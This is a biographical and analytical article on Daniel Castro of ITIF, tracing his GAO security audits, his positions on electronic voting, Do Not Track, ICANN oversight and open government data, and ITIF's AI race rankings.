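# Daniel Castro: his career from government IT auditor to president of ITIF

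## Education, federal security audits and arrival at ITIF

Daniel Castro is an American technology policy analyst and the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, DC. He joined the staff in 2007 and succeeded its founder, Robert Atkinson, as president on 4 May 2026, as ITIF (2026) announced that day. Most of his published work concerns what governments should do about data, the internet and artificial intelligence. He trained in computer security and came to ITIF from a job auditing federal agencies' computer systems.

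Castro earned a B.S. in foreign service at Georgetown University and then an M.S. in information security technology and management at Carnegie Mellon University. His official ITIF biography, *Daniel Castro*, lists both degrees but gives no years. He was also a visiting scientist at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, where he built virtual training simulations so that clients could practise with current security tools. The biography places that post early in his career, before his government job, but according to the author note in his *Stop the Presses* (2007), an early ITIF paper, he still held it in September 2007, after he had left government and while he was working for ITIF. Both accounts can be right if he kept the post for several years.

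Castro's government job was at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. His Wilson Center and Federalist Society biographies credit him with contributing to GAO reports on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Both use the same sentence, and the Federalist Society says such biographies are mostly supplied by their subjects.

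GAO lists the main contributors at the end of each report, and these lists support this claim for one report on each agency. Daniel Castro is listed in the SEC report of March 2007, GAO's *Information Security* (2007), and a Daniel D. Castro is listed in GAO's FDIC report of May 2007. He is not listed in the previous year's reports on the same agencies, GAO's *Information Security* (2006) on the SEC and GAO's August 2006 report on the FDIC. The auditors did the fieldwork for the 2007 SEC report between May and November 2006, which would fit a fairly short stay at GAO, though he may have worked on other agencies before that.

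### What the auditors did at the SEC

The March 2006 report, which Castro did not work on, shows what the work involves and set the baseline for the one he did work on. GAO was auditing the SEC's financial statements. Because the underlying figures were stored on computers, the auditors also had to find out who could access those figures. They worked at SEC headquarters in Washington and at its computer facility in Alexandria, Virginia, from June to October 2005.

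The auditors read the SEC's security policies, plans and earlier reports. They asked security staff, system administrators and managers whether each control existed and worked, then tested controls on the systems and watched them in operation. They also rechecked the weaknesses still open from the previous audit. Finally, to identify causes, they compared the SEC's management of security with the programme that the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 requires of every agency, which includes risk assessments, written policies, staff training, yearly testing and a plan for fixing each known fault. The SEC saw a draft and replied in writing. GAO then published the general findings and put the technical detail in a separate report with restricted circulation.

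The SEC had fixed only 8 of the 51 weaknesses left over from the year before, and GAO found 15 new ones, leaving 58 unresolved. Most concerned electronic access. Users could alter sensitive files they had no need to change. Two financial applications kept no audit trail (a log of who did what), and at least two servers had no virus protection. Some financial staff could act as both security officer and system administrator for the same application, so others might not notice if one of them abused it. Some weaknesses were physical, such as unlocked wiring closets. In a disaster-recovery test, the SEC restored only 12 of its 20 major applications.

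GAO traced most of this to a security programme that existed only in part, and its seven recommendations were mostly managerial:

- write down and follow a process for assessing risk
- finish the security policies, several of which were still drafts
- make sure that everyone completes the annual training
- test the controls, including those in the general system on which the major applications depend
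- track every known weakness until somebody fixes it
- set up a programme for handling security incidents
- keep fully tested plans for restoring operations

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, accepted all seven.

A year later, in the report that lists Castro, GAO said the SEC had fixed 58 of 71 old weaknesses. GAO does not explain why the 2007 report starts from 71 weaknesses when the 2006 report left 58 open, but the improvement is too large for the discrepancy to matter much. GAO gave much of the credit to senior managers, who had started to take an active part. The auditors again found 15 new weaknesses, and the SEC had acted on 11 of them before the review ended. One remote-access program let a user connect to the internet and the internal network at the same time, so an attacker who had taken over the user's computer could reach the internal network. At one site, the guards did not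 inspect photo identification. The SEC had also made a significant change to its general ledger system without repeating the security tests that its own policy required, and the auditors found three weaknesses there that the SEC had missed.

Seven of the 15 "new" weaknesses were already on the SEC's own list of repairs, and the SEC had marked four of those as closed without effectively fixing them. GAO made three public recommendations this time, and its recommendation tracker for *Information Security* (2007) lists all three as implemented, one verified in fiscal 2008 and two in fiscal 2009. It is unclear from the acknowledgments which parts of the audit were Castro's.

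The FDIC was in better shape, having fixed 21 of 26 earlier weaknesses by the time of the audit Castro worked on, according to the summary in GAO's *Information Security* (2007). It fully accepted seven of the 12 new recommendations and partly accepted the other five. One of those five was to lock an office where the auditors had found a workstation with access to a payroll system. FDIC managers answered that a lock would add nothing because the software required a password twice and encrypted its traffic, but they removed the software anyway. Within months Castro was writing about a similar question on a much larger scale, which was how far a system should depend on physical custody when cryptography might protect it instead.

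### The think tank he joined

ITIF was barely a year old. Atkinson had founded it in 2006, after directing the Technology & New Economy Project at the Progressive Policy Institute, another Washington think tank, according to a government biography, EDA's *Robert Atkinson*. ITIF's stated mission is to develop and promote policies that speed up innovation and raise productivity. In 2007 it described its agenda as "pro-productivity, pro-innovation and pro-technology".

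Castro's 2026 biography describes ITIF as the world's top-ranked think tank for science and technology policy. ITIF (2025) attributed this ranking to the University of Pennsylvania's Global Go To Think Tank Index when it named Castro as its next president. That announcement linked to the 2020 edition, so the biography's present-tense claim relies on a ranking that is about six years old.

ITIF describes itself as independent, nonprofit and nonpartisan, most recently in a trade filing by Balbontin and Nagrath (2026), but that description doesn't identify who funds its work. *Comments of ITIF* argues for a US investigation of the European Union over unfair trade practices and accuses South Korea's competition authority of bias against American companies. Large American technology firms would welcome both positions. An analyst can hold such views without being paid to, so the match with company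 interests is weak evidence of influence, but it is a reason to name the donors alongside the conclusions.

Castro faced this suspicion almost immediately. Four days before the launch of his paper on electronic voting, a blogger demanded that ITIF show that nobody with an interest in paperless voting had funded or commissioned the paper (Sourcery, *Poisoning the Well on Electronic Voting*, 2007). The blogger did not claim to have found a sponsor. In the paper, Castro thanks Atkinson and four other colleagues for their input and mentions no funder.

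### Paper trails and electronic voting

The paper was aimed at H.R. 811, a bill from Representative Holt of New Jersey that Congress was about to consider. The bill would have required every direct recording electronic (DRE) machine to print a paper record that the voter could inspect and officials could later count. People vote on these machines by touchscreen or button, and the votes are stored electronically. ITIF launched the paper on 18 September 2007. *Stop the Presses* (2007), ITIF's notice for the launch, called the focus on paper trails "unjustified". The advertised speakers included Representative Vernon Ehlers, who had a rival bill that required verification but did not specify paper.

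Castro, then a senior analyst, agreed that voting machines needed checking but objected to a law that made paper the only way to do it. He said voters want three guarantees: that the machine interpreted the vote correctly, that it recorded the vote as cast, and that the vote reached the final tally as recorded. He argued that a printout helps with the second but not the third, because the voter cannot know what happens to the slip afterwards. Somebody can still stuff the ballot box, lose it or spoil its contents, so an election with paper trails depends on the same locks and poll watchers as one without. Paper also costs money, printers jam, and a continuous roll of printouts preserves the order in which people voted, which could expose their choices. He cited an experiment from the Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project in which the machines were set up to introduce errors. Voters were ten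 times more successful at catching the errors when they heard their choices read back than when they read them on paper.

Castro's preferred alternative was cryptography. In a system called VoteHere, the machine encrypts the ballot and gives the voter a receipt that does not reveal the choice. Officials post every encrypted ballot online, where voters can confirm that their own has arrived unaltered. The officials then shuffle the ballots, with a mathematical proof that the shuffle added and changed nothing, and only after that decrypt and count them. Scratch & Vote, his other example, never decrypts an individual ballot. It uses a form of encryption with the property

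encrypt(a) + encrypt(b) = encrypt(a + b)

so that anyone can add up the encrypted votes, and officials need to decrypt only the total.

The voter still cannot tell whether the machine encrypted the right choice. Castro addresses this with a test called cut and choose. The machine produces two encrypted ballots, and the voter chooses one to open and check, then casts the other. If the machine has falsified one of them, the voter has a 50 per cent chance of catching it. If every voter runs the test, a machine that falsifies a ballot ten times has a (1/2)^10 chance, or about one in a thousand, of going undetected.

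He recommended that Congress and the states allow fully electronic ballots and require some form of verifiable audit trail, and that Congress pay for trials of the cryptographic systems. He had good reason to complain about funding, because Congress had never appropriated the $30 million that a 2002 law authorised for pilots and research, while the new proposals would have provided about $1 billion for machines with printers.

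The main objection came from Princeton a day after the launch, in *Response to ITIF Voting Report* (Robinson, 2007), which Robinson wrote with a colleague, drawing on discussions with three others. Castro had warned that if the paper and electronic records disagreed, nobody would know which to trust. Robinson replied that a disagreement is a sure sign that something has gone wrong, and that officials can sometimes work out which record is more reliable. Robinson argued that people should worry instead about errors or attacks that produce no disagreement because there is no second record to compare, and concluded that paper and electronic voting together, done properly, are better than the best version of either alone.

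This seems right, and Castro's own leading example supports it. He spent a page on the 1948 Senate primary in Texas, in which Lyndon Johnson's allies added 200 votes to one county's return days after the election. Castro offered it as proof that paper ballots invite fraud. But as he tells it, Johnson's opponent exposed the fraud by inspecting a paper list of voters, on which the last 200 names were in a different ink, in one handwriting and in alphabetical order. (The story does have a detail on Castro's side, which is that nobody could add votes in San Antonio once officials there had certified the totals from its mechanical machines.)

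Castro was also more lenient about known flaws than his former employer, GAO. Earlier that summer a team working for California's secretary of state had documented security holes in the state's voting machines. Castro called the attacks "inconsequential" because the testers had set aside the guards and procedures that surround a real election. In 2006 the FDIC had used a similar argument to defend a vulnerable computer in its testing lab, and GAO rejected it: "Even with mitigating controls, such vulnerability increases risk." Castro sounded more cautious at the launch than in the paper. According to Route Fifty's *Group calls paper trail 'a mistake'* (2007), he cited the California tests, after which the state had withdrawn approval from several types of machine, as a reason for better testing.

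Castro also claimed that a paper mandate would freeze innovation. Michael Shamos, a Carnegie Mellon researcher whose work Castro cites, argued much the same. A voting researcher replied in CITP's *Shamos on paper trails* (2008) that such laws would not stop anyone from studying alternatives, and that the draft federal standards already had an "innovation class" through which new designs could win approval. The disagreement was partly about timing. Castro was comparing paper with systems that, by his own account, still needed pilot tests, whereas many supporters of paper wanted a stopgap for machines already in use, as Ars Technica pointed out in a passage quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *ITIF E-Voting Report* (2007). Some states did not wait for cryptographic alternatives. By 2007, according to Pew, a growing number were already phasing out their paperless machines, only a few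 years after buying them.

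## Testimony on privacy and internet governance

In his voting paper, Castro opposed a law that would have required every machine to use one technique, the printed record. Three years later he made a similar complaint about online privacy. On 2 December 2010, still a senior analyst at ITIF, he testified before a House subcommittee about "Do Not Track", a proposed single mechanism for internet users to tell companies not to record their browsing for advertising. No bill existed yet, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had endorsed the idea the day before.

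### Two ways to stop tracking

Most tracking at the time relied on cookies, small files that a website asks the browser to store. A shop might use one to remember the contents of a customer's basket. Advertising networks also set cookies, and because a network places ads on many sites, it can recognise the same browser on each and build a profile of the user's interests. In his written testimony, *"Do-Not-Track" Legislation*, Castro (2010) gave the example of CNN's site, where a visitor received cookies from several advertising companies as well as from CNN.

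He described two designs for preventing this. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had proposed the first in 2007. Advertisers would have to give the FTC a list of the internet domains they used to track people, and browser makers would have to build in a function that blocked those domains. In the second design, the browser would send a signal with its requests for web pages, and any server that received it would have to refrain from giving that user a persistent identifier. The second design depends on companies obeying the signal, while a blocklist works without advertisers' cooperation as long as the list is complete.

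Castro spent more time on the signal, which had become the more popular design. He said it would require changes to websites, browsers and other software, and that consumers would end up paying for them. Programs that show ads without using the web's standard protocol would need their own version of it. The signal would probably also not cover deep packet inspection, in which an internet provider examines the traffic on its network to select ads. He doubted that the government could enforce it, because it is much harder to tell what a distant server has recorded than to tell when a telemarketer has broken the rules.

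### The free-rider argument

Castro thought supporters were wrong to model Do Not Track on the National Do Not Call Registry, which lets people refuse telemarketing calls. A telephone has a fixed number that can go on a list, he argued, but people share and change internet addresses. Joining the registry reduces unwanted calls, while people who opt out of tracking still get ads, which are less relevant to them. Most importantly, a telemarketing call gives the household nothing in return, while online ads pay for free email, news and search, so Castro wrote that Do Not Track was "like getting the free telephone service without taking the marketing calls."

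This analogy isn't quite right, because people who opt out of tracking still take the marketing calls, but from callers who know less about them. A site loses the difference in price between a targeted ad and an untargeted one.

Castro called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by making the selfish choice but everyone is worse off if they all make it. One person opting out hardly affects the supply of free content, but if a large share of users opt out, there is less for everybody. He concluded that the government should not make it easier for people to act in ways that harm society.

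The argument needs a condition that Castro did not establish. Suppose that all users are alike, that opting out is worth *b* to each of them, and that each opt-out costs every user *c* in lost content. With *N* users, people opt out whenever *b* > *c*, which will be common because *c* is tiny. But a mass opt-out leaves them worse off only if

*b* < *N* × *c*

that is, only if they value the lost content more than they value not being tracked. If they care more about privacy, then a mass opt-out is an improvement, even with fewer free sites.

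There is also a tension between his premises. He said that most consumers are not bothered by targeted advertising. If so, few will opt out and the damage will be small. The damage is large only if a lot of people dislike tracking enough to change a setting. (A browser that sent the signal by default would be another matter, and Microsoft later released one.)

Castro said that people should be able to avoid targeted ads, and he listed existing tools for doing so, including AdBlock. But someone who uses AdBlock contributes no advertising revenue, so by his own reasoning that person is a worse free rider than someone who opts out of tracking. Eben Moglen, a Columbia law professor on the same panel, observed that anyone could already block every ad for free and that "Civilization has not collapsed" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Do-Not-Track Legislation*, 2013). Castro also noted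 that sites could turn away people who opted out, as some already did with users of ad blockers. This would remedy free riding without limiting the opt-out.

### Testing the argument with its own figures

Castro cited a study which found that targeted ads cost 2.68 times as much as untargeted ones. Take a site that sells only targeted ads, and suppose that a share *s* of its users opt out and see untargeted ads instead. The fraction of revenue lost is

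*s* × (2.68 − 1) / 2.68 ≈ 0.63 × *s*

If 10 per cent of users opt out, the site loses about 6 per cent of its revenue. If half opt out, it loses about 31 per cent, which would be serious for a newspaper.

Few sites were in that position, though. The study came from the Network Advertising Initiative (2010), a coalition of online marketing companies, which submitted it to the FTC. Behaviourally targeted ads brought in only 17.9 per cent of the surveyed networks' revenue. A site with that mix would lose about 6 per cent of its revenue if half its users opted out, and about 11 per cent if they all did. Some networks depended on targeting far more than others. Counting small and large networks equally, the average share was just over 40 per cent, and a site with that share would lose about 13 per cent of its revenue if half its users opted out.

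The 2.68 figure is also an unweighted average across networks. Weighted by the networks' targeted-ad revenue, the average prices were $4.12 per thousand views for targeted ads and $1.98 for untargeted ones, a ratio of about 2.08. With that ratio, the 31 per cent loss becomes 26 per cent. Neither ratio shows what the same space would earn with and without tracking, because the audiences differ. Advertisers paid $4.99 per thousand views to reach people interested in cars but $2.52 for the home, family and parenting category.

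The coalition had sponsored the study, and 12 of its members supplied the data. Howard Beales, the economist who wrote it, had headed consumer protection at the FTC. According to MediaPost's *NAI Says Marketers Pay More Than Twice As Much For Behavioral Targeting*, the coalition released the study to discourage policymakers from enacting tough privacy rules. Beales disclosed the sponsorship on his first page. In his testimony, Castro called it "one study" and did not mention who had paid for it, although the web address in his footnote was the coalition's. Members of Congress would have wanted to know about the sponsorship, even though it doesn't make the prices wrong.

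His other main source, Goldfarb and Tucker's *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011), was independent and much stronger. It used surveys of 3.3 million people about 9,596 advertising campaigns. For each campaign, about half the respondents had been randomly chosen to see the ad, and all of them said whether they were likely to buy the product. Goldfarb and Tucker measured how the effect of ads changed after five European countries implemented a 2002 EU privacy directive, and compared that with the change elsewhere. Seeing an ad had raised purchase intent by 2.63 percentage points. The laws were associated with a fall of 1.71 points in that effect, or about 65 per cent.

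They also checked whether Europeans had grown tired of ads. Ads worked as well as before on Europeans who visited sites outside Europe, but less well on non-Europeans who visited European sites, which points to the law as the cause. The drop was greatest on general-interest sites such as news sites, which supports Castro's concern about newspapers.

This result is hard to turn into a forecast for Do Not Track. The European laws restricted the tracking of all visitors, while Do Not Track would have affected only those who opted out. Goldfarb and Tucker also had no data on websites' revenue. They roughly calculated that display advertising revenue could fall from $8 billion to $2.8 billion if American advertisers cut spending in line with the loss of effectiveness. In the version published online five weeks before the hearing, they called such figures "worst-case" scenarios.

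Castro's written testimony applied this calculation to European advertisers and said that European governments were essentially limiting internet companies to less than half of what they could otherwise earn, although nobody had measured that effect. At the hearing, Representative Zack Space asked for measurable data on how tracking legislation would affect the industry. Castro answered that the loss would be about $5 billion. He correctly linked this figure to the US economy but left out the caveat. Space then told the next witness that a loss of this size would probably affect poorer people's access to the internet.

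### The case for Do Not Track

That witness was Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America, who replied that a study of the European directive was not exactly on point. *"Do-Not-Track" Legislation* (Grant, 2010) proposed a standard browser setting that trackers would be legally required to honour. The FTC would use audits and "mystery browsing" to check compliance. Ads based on the page a person is reading would continue as before. She cited a 2009 survey in which 66 per cent of respondents did not want ads tailored to their interests, rising to 84 per cent if the tailoring relied on following them across other websites. (Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, so the figures probably overstate how many people would give up free content for privacy.) She also recalled that telemarketing had survived the Do Not Call registry despite predictions of disaster.

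The FTC argued that self-regulation had been too slow. Its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Do Not Track* (2010) lists the failings of the existing opt-outs: few people knew about them, some might stop targeted ads without stopping the tracking, and people who blocked ordinary third-party cookies could still be followed by other means. The Commission agreed with Castro that a registry of users would not work, and it wanted to preserve the benefits of targeted advertising. It favoured a browser signal backed by an enforceable requirement to obey it. Commissioner William Kovacic dissented, calling the endorsement premature. On Castro's point about enforcement, the FTC's David Vladeck said that investigators could find violators by the digital footprints that tracking leaves.

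Castro proposed regulating harmful uses of data instead. He suggested, half in jest, a "Do Not Harm" list for people who did not want an employer to fire them over health information found online, or a bank to raise their interest rate because of their browsing history. He added that no list was needed because the law should protect everyone from such treatment. Grant also wanted to ban the use of tracking profiles in employment, insurance, housing and credit. They disagreed over whether people should also be able to stop the data collection.

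Castro's doubts about enforcement also weaken his own proposal. If outsiders cannot see what a server records, they will also struggle to see why a bank turned down a loan. Enforcing a rule on use means detecting misuse after it happens, often when the victim does not know about it, whereas an opt-out leaves less data to misuse. Rules on use do have the advantage of also covering data that people hand over willingly.

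### What became of it

Congress never passed a Do Not Track law. Browser makers began adding the signal within months anyway, which suggests that Castro had overestimated that part of the cost. But most websites ignored the signal. Joseph Pasqua of the security company Symantec had correctly warned at the hearing that a browser setting was not enough without enforcement on the server side. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, spent years trying to agree on what companies should do when they received the signal. Microsoft's decision in 2012 to switch it on by default gave advertisers a reason to disregard it. The group closed in January 2019, and Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year.

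Castro's prediction of a large revenue loss therefore never had a real test. The idea has since returned in state law. California requires companies to treat a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, as a request not to sell or share the user's data. The economic dispute continues. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (2026) calls possible harm to publishers a central concern in the privacy debate, while Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) argue that regulating behavioural ads may reduce harms to consumers without leaving them worse off overall.

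### ICANN and the end of US oversight

On 10 April 2014 Castro asked another House subcommittee to keep the US government involved in ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. ICANN did part of this work under contract to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. In March 2014 the NTIA had announced that it intended to hand its role to a "global multistakeholder community" of companies, technical experts, civil society groups and governments.

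Castro testified at the House Committee on the Judiciary's 2014 hearing, *Should the Department of Commerce Relinquish Direct Oversight Over ICANN?* He compared ICANN to an industry that regulates itself under FTC oversight, and argued that nobody would remove the FTC just because such an industry behaved well. Without American oversight, he said, ICANN could become "the world's largest unregulated monopoly". It collected between 18 and 25 cents each time somebody registered, renewed or transferred a domain name, and could raise these fees at its own discretion. Its annual revenue had grown from under $6 million in 2003 to over $70 million in 2012, then passed $230 million in 2013 as it added new top-level domains (endings such as .com). He also warned of a "UN-style takeover" from within if governments turned their advisory role at ICANN into control.

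Castro wanted the handover to depend on agreement between Congress and the administration, but he did not ask Congress to forbid it. He wanted GAO, his former employer, to help identify the risks. He also thought the NTIA should replace its broad principles with detailed criteria and explain what would happen under any plan if ICANN later changed its own rules.

The government's witness, Strickling (2014), in *Testimony of The Honorable Lawrence E. Strickling*, answered that there was less to give up than critics supposed. The NTIA's part in changing the internet's central directory was clerical, and it had never had the contractual power to regulate ICANN. Any plan would need broad support and would have to satisfy four principles:

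- support the multistakeholder model
- keep the domain name system secure and stable
- meet the needs of the organisations that rely on the service
- keep the internet open

The NTIA would reject any plan that put governments in charge, and it could extend the contract by up to four years if no acceptable plan was ready. Strickling also thought the handover would help prevent authoritarian governments from gaining too much influence over the internet.

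Castro rebutted the claim that the NTIA's role was only clerical by pointing out that in 2012 the agency had used its oversight to make ICANN adopt a conflict-of-interest policy. Because the NTIA awarded ICANN's contract, it had influence over ICANN even without formal power to regulate it.

GAO examined the plan and in 2015 recommended that the NTIA use a structured framework to evaluate the proposal, which is close to what Castro had requested. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, a year later than first planned. By then ICANN had adopted new bylaws that let its community reject budgets and remove directors. So far the worst outcomes have not happened. Governments still have an advisory role, and ICANN's basic fee of 18 cents rose to 20 cents only in 2025. American law also still applies, and in 2020 ICANN blocked the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm after California's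 attorney general objected. Castro's warning may have added to the pressure for the new bylaws, but many others were asking for the same thing.

### From holding back to asking for a law

Castro later testified at a House hearing on reforming the FTC, probably the one held on 24 May 2016 on a package of 17 bills. The subject was close to his 2010 argument that regulators should concentrate on conduct that causes real injury. He also submitted written statements to Congress without appearing as a witness, including one in May 2015. Members cannot question a written statement, whereas questioning in 2010 revealed the source of the $5 billion figure.

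On 16 February 2022 he testified before the Committee on House Administration and urged Congress to pass a federal privacy law. In 2010 he had asked Congress to "tread lightly". The main change since then was that California, Virginia and Colorado had passed broad privacy laws, so if Congress did nothing, companies would face a growing set of different state rules. A month before the hearing, Castro and two ITIF colleagues had projected that fifty such laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, though only three states had passed one.

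His underlying view had changed less. In 2010 he had already said that policymakers should not avoid all privacy regulation, and had called for clearer legal protections and remedies for people affected by a breach. He was also judging privacy rules mainly by how much they would cost businesses and reduce the supply of free services. A single national law fits that view much better if it replaces the state laws than if it is added to them.

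Castro and privacy advocates still disagree on this question. In April 2026, shortly before he became ITIF's president, Castro supported the SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, objected to it. EPIC has long argued that a federal privacy law should set a minimum standard and let states go further.

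## The Center for Data Innovation and his advisory posts

ITIF opened the Center for Data Innovation, a research centre, on 15 July 2013 with Castro as its director, a post he held when he testified about ICANN in 2014. In the launch announcement, *New Policy Research Center* (2013), he said the centre would explain data to people in government and government to people in the data industries.

Castro's biography says he founded the centre, while Atkinson, quoted by ITIF (2015), said that ITIF launched it. Both can be true, because the Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* describes it as part of ITIF. Castro's (2018) press release, *Congress Passes the OPEN Government Data Act*, instead called it an institute "affiliated with" ITIF, which might lead a reader to treat the two as independent of each other.

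The centre began with a weekly newsletter, an annual Data Innovation Day and a research trip across the United States to see how communities and industries were using data. In November 2015 it opened a policy programme in Brussels under Paul MacDonnell, and it now has staff in Washington, London and Brussels. It publishes reports and press statements, holds events for legislators and commissions opinion polls, including one in 2024 on Americans' views of AI.

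One of the center's themes is the "data divide". On ITIF's podcast, Castro argued that for many people the main problem is that organisations collect too little data about them. Walking directions are poor where nobody has mapped the sidewalks, and health research overlooks communities that are missing from the records. He blamed privacy laws for some of this. These laws can conflict with the collection and use of medical and school records, but they hardly affect sidewalk maps, which contain no personal data. Castro's example was inBloom, a nonprofit that processed student data for schools and closed after objections about privacy. Atkinson added a study by Catherine Tucker, whose work on European advertising Castro had cited in 2010. Atkinson said it found higher infant mortality among poor Black families in states that restricted the sharing of health data.

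### The OPEN Government Data Act

ITIF's biography of Castro credits him with "a key role" in advancing the OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019. This claim is easier to check than most claims of influence because several other groups worked on the bill and some wrote about it.

Open data is machine-readable data that anyone can find and reuse. The Obama administration had been promoting it since 2009, when it launched the website Data.gov and told each agency to publish at least three valuable datasets. In 2013 it made open, machine-readable formats the default for government information. But a later president could revoke these policies. In *Accelerating Data Innovation*, Castro and New (2015) therefore asked Congress to write open data policy into law, the first of their 12 recommendations. Castro told the trade publication FedScoop (*6 ways Congress can better encourage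 open data*) that he wanted the policy to be "permanent and not tied to any administration."

The Act applies to "data assets", which it defines as collections of data that may be grouped together. As Congressional Research Service's *The OPEN Government Data Act* (2022) and Social Security Administration's *The President Signs H.R. 4174, Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2019) explain, each agency must:

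- keep an inventory of all the data assets that it creates, collects or controls
- release its public data assets in machine-readable form
- supply those assets, or links to them, to a central federal catalogue
- appoint a chief data officer who is not a political appointee

An agency decides what counts as public using the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request government records but exempts some, such as those whose release would invade someone's privacy. Under FOIA an agency could often wait for a request, but the new law requires it to make data "open by default".

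The bill took almost three years to pass. On 14 April 2016 three of its four sponsors presented it at an event that the centre hosted with the Data Coalition, a trade association for companies that work with open data. The Senate passed it unanimously at the end of that year, but the House did not act. In 2017 supporters got it into the annual defence bill, but Congress removed it from the final version. That October, House Speaker Paul Ryan and Senator Patty Murray included its text in a larger bill on using evidence in policymaking. The House gave the larger bill final approval by 356 votes to 17 on 21 December 2018, and President Trump signed it on 14 January 2019.

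The best outside evidence for Castro's role comes from Alex Howard, who worked on the bill as deputy director of the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government advocacy group. In E Pluribus Unum's *Congress votes to make open government data the default* (2018), Howard thanked seven people, including Castro and his colleague Joshua New, and said some of the seven had gone with him to meet congressional staff. But he singled out Christian Hoehner of the Data Coalition for "extraordinary yeoman's work" and credited the coalition's founder, Hudson Hollister, with drafting the original bill.

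The sponsors' statements also place the centre among several supporters. *Senate Passes Schatz-Sasse Data Transparency Legislation*, from Senator Brian Schatz's office, lists it as one of six, along with the US Chamber of Commerce. *Lawmakers Push for Open Data in Government*, also from Schatz's office, quoted Castro and Hollister when the sponsors reintroduced the bill. A later history by Austin, Mader and colleagues in *Future of Open Data* does not name the centre and attributes the decisive momentum to Ryan and Murray.

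Castro contributed to the law, and "a key role" is fair if it means that he was one of several important advocates. He helped most at the start, by making the case for a law 11 months before the bill appeared and by giving its sponsors a platform. The centre has claimed more. ITIF's *Bipartisan OPEN Government Data Act* (2016) described it as the first think tank to call attention to the need for such a law. By 2018 Castro was calling it the first organization to call for one, a broader claim that also covers trade associations and campaign groups. Howard's account neither confirms nor refutes this broader claim.

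The law has done less than its supporters expected. Castro and New had predicted a "minimal shift in government practices", since agencies were already following most of the policy. But agencies needed instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. According to GAO, these were due by July 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) reports that OMB did not issue them until 15 January 2025.

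The instructions also give agencies a lot of discretion. OMB reads "data asset" to mean structured data, such as a table, which could exclude documents that people can obtain under FOIA. Agencies may weigh the costs and benefits of converting data to an open format, and they don't have to record how they decided. Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026) also notes that the Act does not require agencies to keep data online. The central catalogue mostly holds descriptions and links, so if an agency takes a file down, the link may no longer work.

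This gap is serious because permanence was Castro's main stated reason for wanting a law. According to the Data Coalition, New said at the 2016 event that the bill would help ensure public data "will be available forever". The Act makes it harder for a president to abandon open data as a policy, but it protects individual datasets much less.

### Scoring the AI race

The centre's research includes reports on the "AI race". The first, in 2019, compared China, the European Union and the United States. *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2021) updated it, using 30 metrics in six categories: talent, research, commercial development, hardware, adoption and data. The United States scored 44.6 out of 100, China 32.0 and the EU 23.3, according to Supply Chain Management Review's *Global Supply Chain Challenge*.

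These scores add up to 99.9, which suggests that the three regions are sharing out a fixed 100 points. If so, a score measures a region's position relative to the other two, and a region can improve and still lose points. The simplest scheme of this kind would divide the points for each metric in proportion to the regions' figures:

region's points = *w* × region's figure / sum of the three figures

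where *w* is the number of points the metric is worth. Take an invented metric worth 4 points, on which the United States has 50, China 20 and the EU 30. The EU gets 1.2 points. If the American and Chinese figures double while the EU's grows by half, to 45, the EU's points fall to about 0.97. A report could then truthfully say that the EU was falling behind, although it had grown by 50 per cent.

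The totals also depend on how many points each category is worth, which is a matter of judgement. According to The Internet of All Things' *The race for AI, here's who's winning*, the United States led in four categories in 2019, while China led in adoption and data. Giving those two categories more weight would shrink the American lead and eventually reverse it. The overall ranking is therefore less informative than the category results, which show where each region is strong.

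The update's main message was that China was narrowing the gap with the United States "in some important areas". The gap in overall scores grew slightly, however, from 11.9 points in 2019 (44.2 for the United States and 32.3 for China) to 12.6 in 2021. China could still have gained in particular areas, but the title of the press release, *EU Drops Behind in the Global AI Race* (Castro, 2021), which says that China "Challenges U.S. Lead", sounds more dramatic than the totals justify. Neither change means much, because nearly half of the 30 metrics still used the old figures. Chinascope quotes the report as saying that it updated 15 metrics and added one.

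The policy advice goes beyond what the scores can support. In the summary of *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, Castro (2021) predicted that without major policy changes the EU would probably stay behind and China would eventually catch up with the United States. He wanted the United States to fund a more active national AI strategy and the EU to make its regulation friendlier to innovation. ITIF had favoured lighter regulation before it had any scores. The scores can show that the EU trails, but not that regulation is the reason. A shortage of investment capital or the lack of large technology companies might also explain the gap.

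The ranking has held up. Stanford HAI's *AI Report* (2021), published two months later, also described the United States and China as the global leaders. Stanford's 2025 index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. In late 2026, the strongest public models are American, while the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail them by some months. China has not closed the gap, but this does not refute Castro's forecast, which gave no date. The 2021 scores are only of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT and the huge investments that followed.

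### Public roles and advisory boards

Castro's one clear government appointment was to the Commerce Data Advisory Council. Penny Pritzker, the Secretary of Commerce, announced its 19 members on 4 March 2015 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Penny Pritzker Announces Top Data Leaders* (2015). The department publishes a great deal of data, including the census and weather records, and wanted outside advice on how to manage and release it. Other members came from universities, local government, and companies such as Google, IBM and LinkedIn. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Commerce Data Advisory Council (CDAC)*, the council advised on subjects including open data standards, privacy and partnerships with business.

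The council could only make recommendations. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Request for Nominations* (2016) shows that it operated under the federal law on advisory committees and that its members served at the Secretary's pleasure. It met five times under President Obama. According to the Benton Institute's *Commerce Sec Penny Pritzker Delivers Opening Remarks at Commerce Data Advisory Council*, Pritzker received its recommendations on data management, open data standards and outside uses of the department's data at the fifth meeting.

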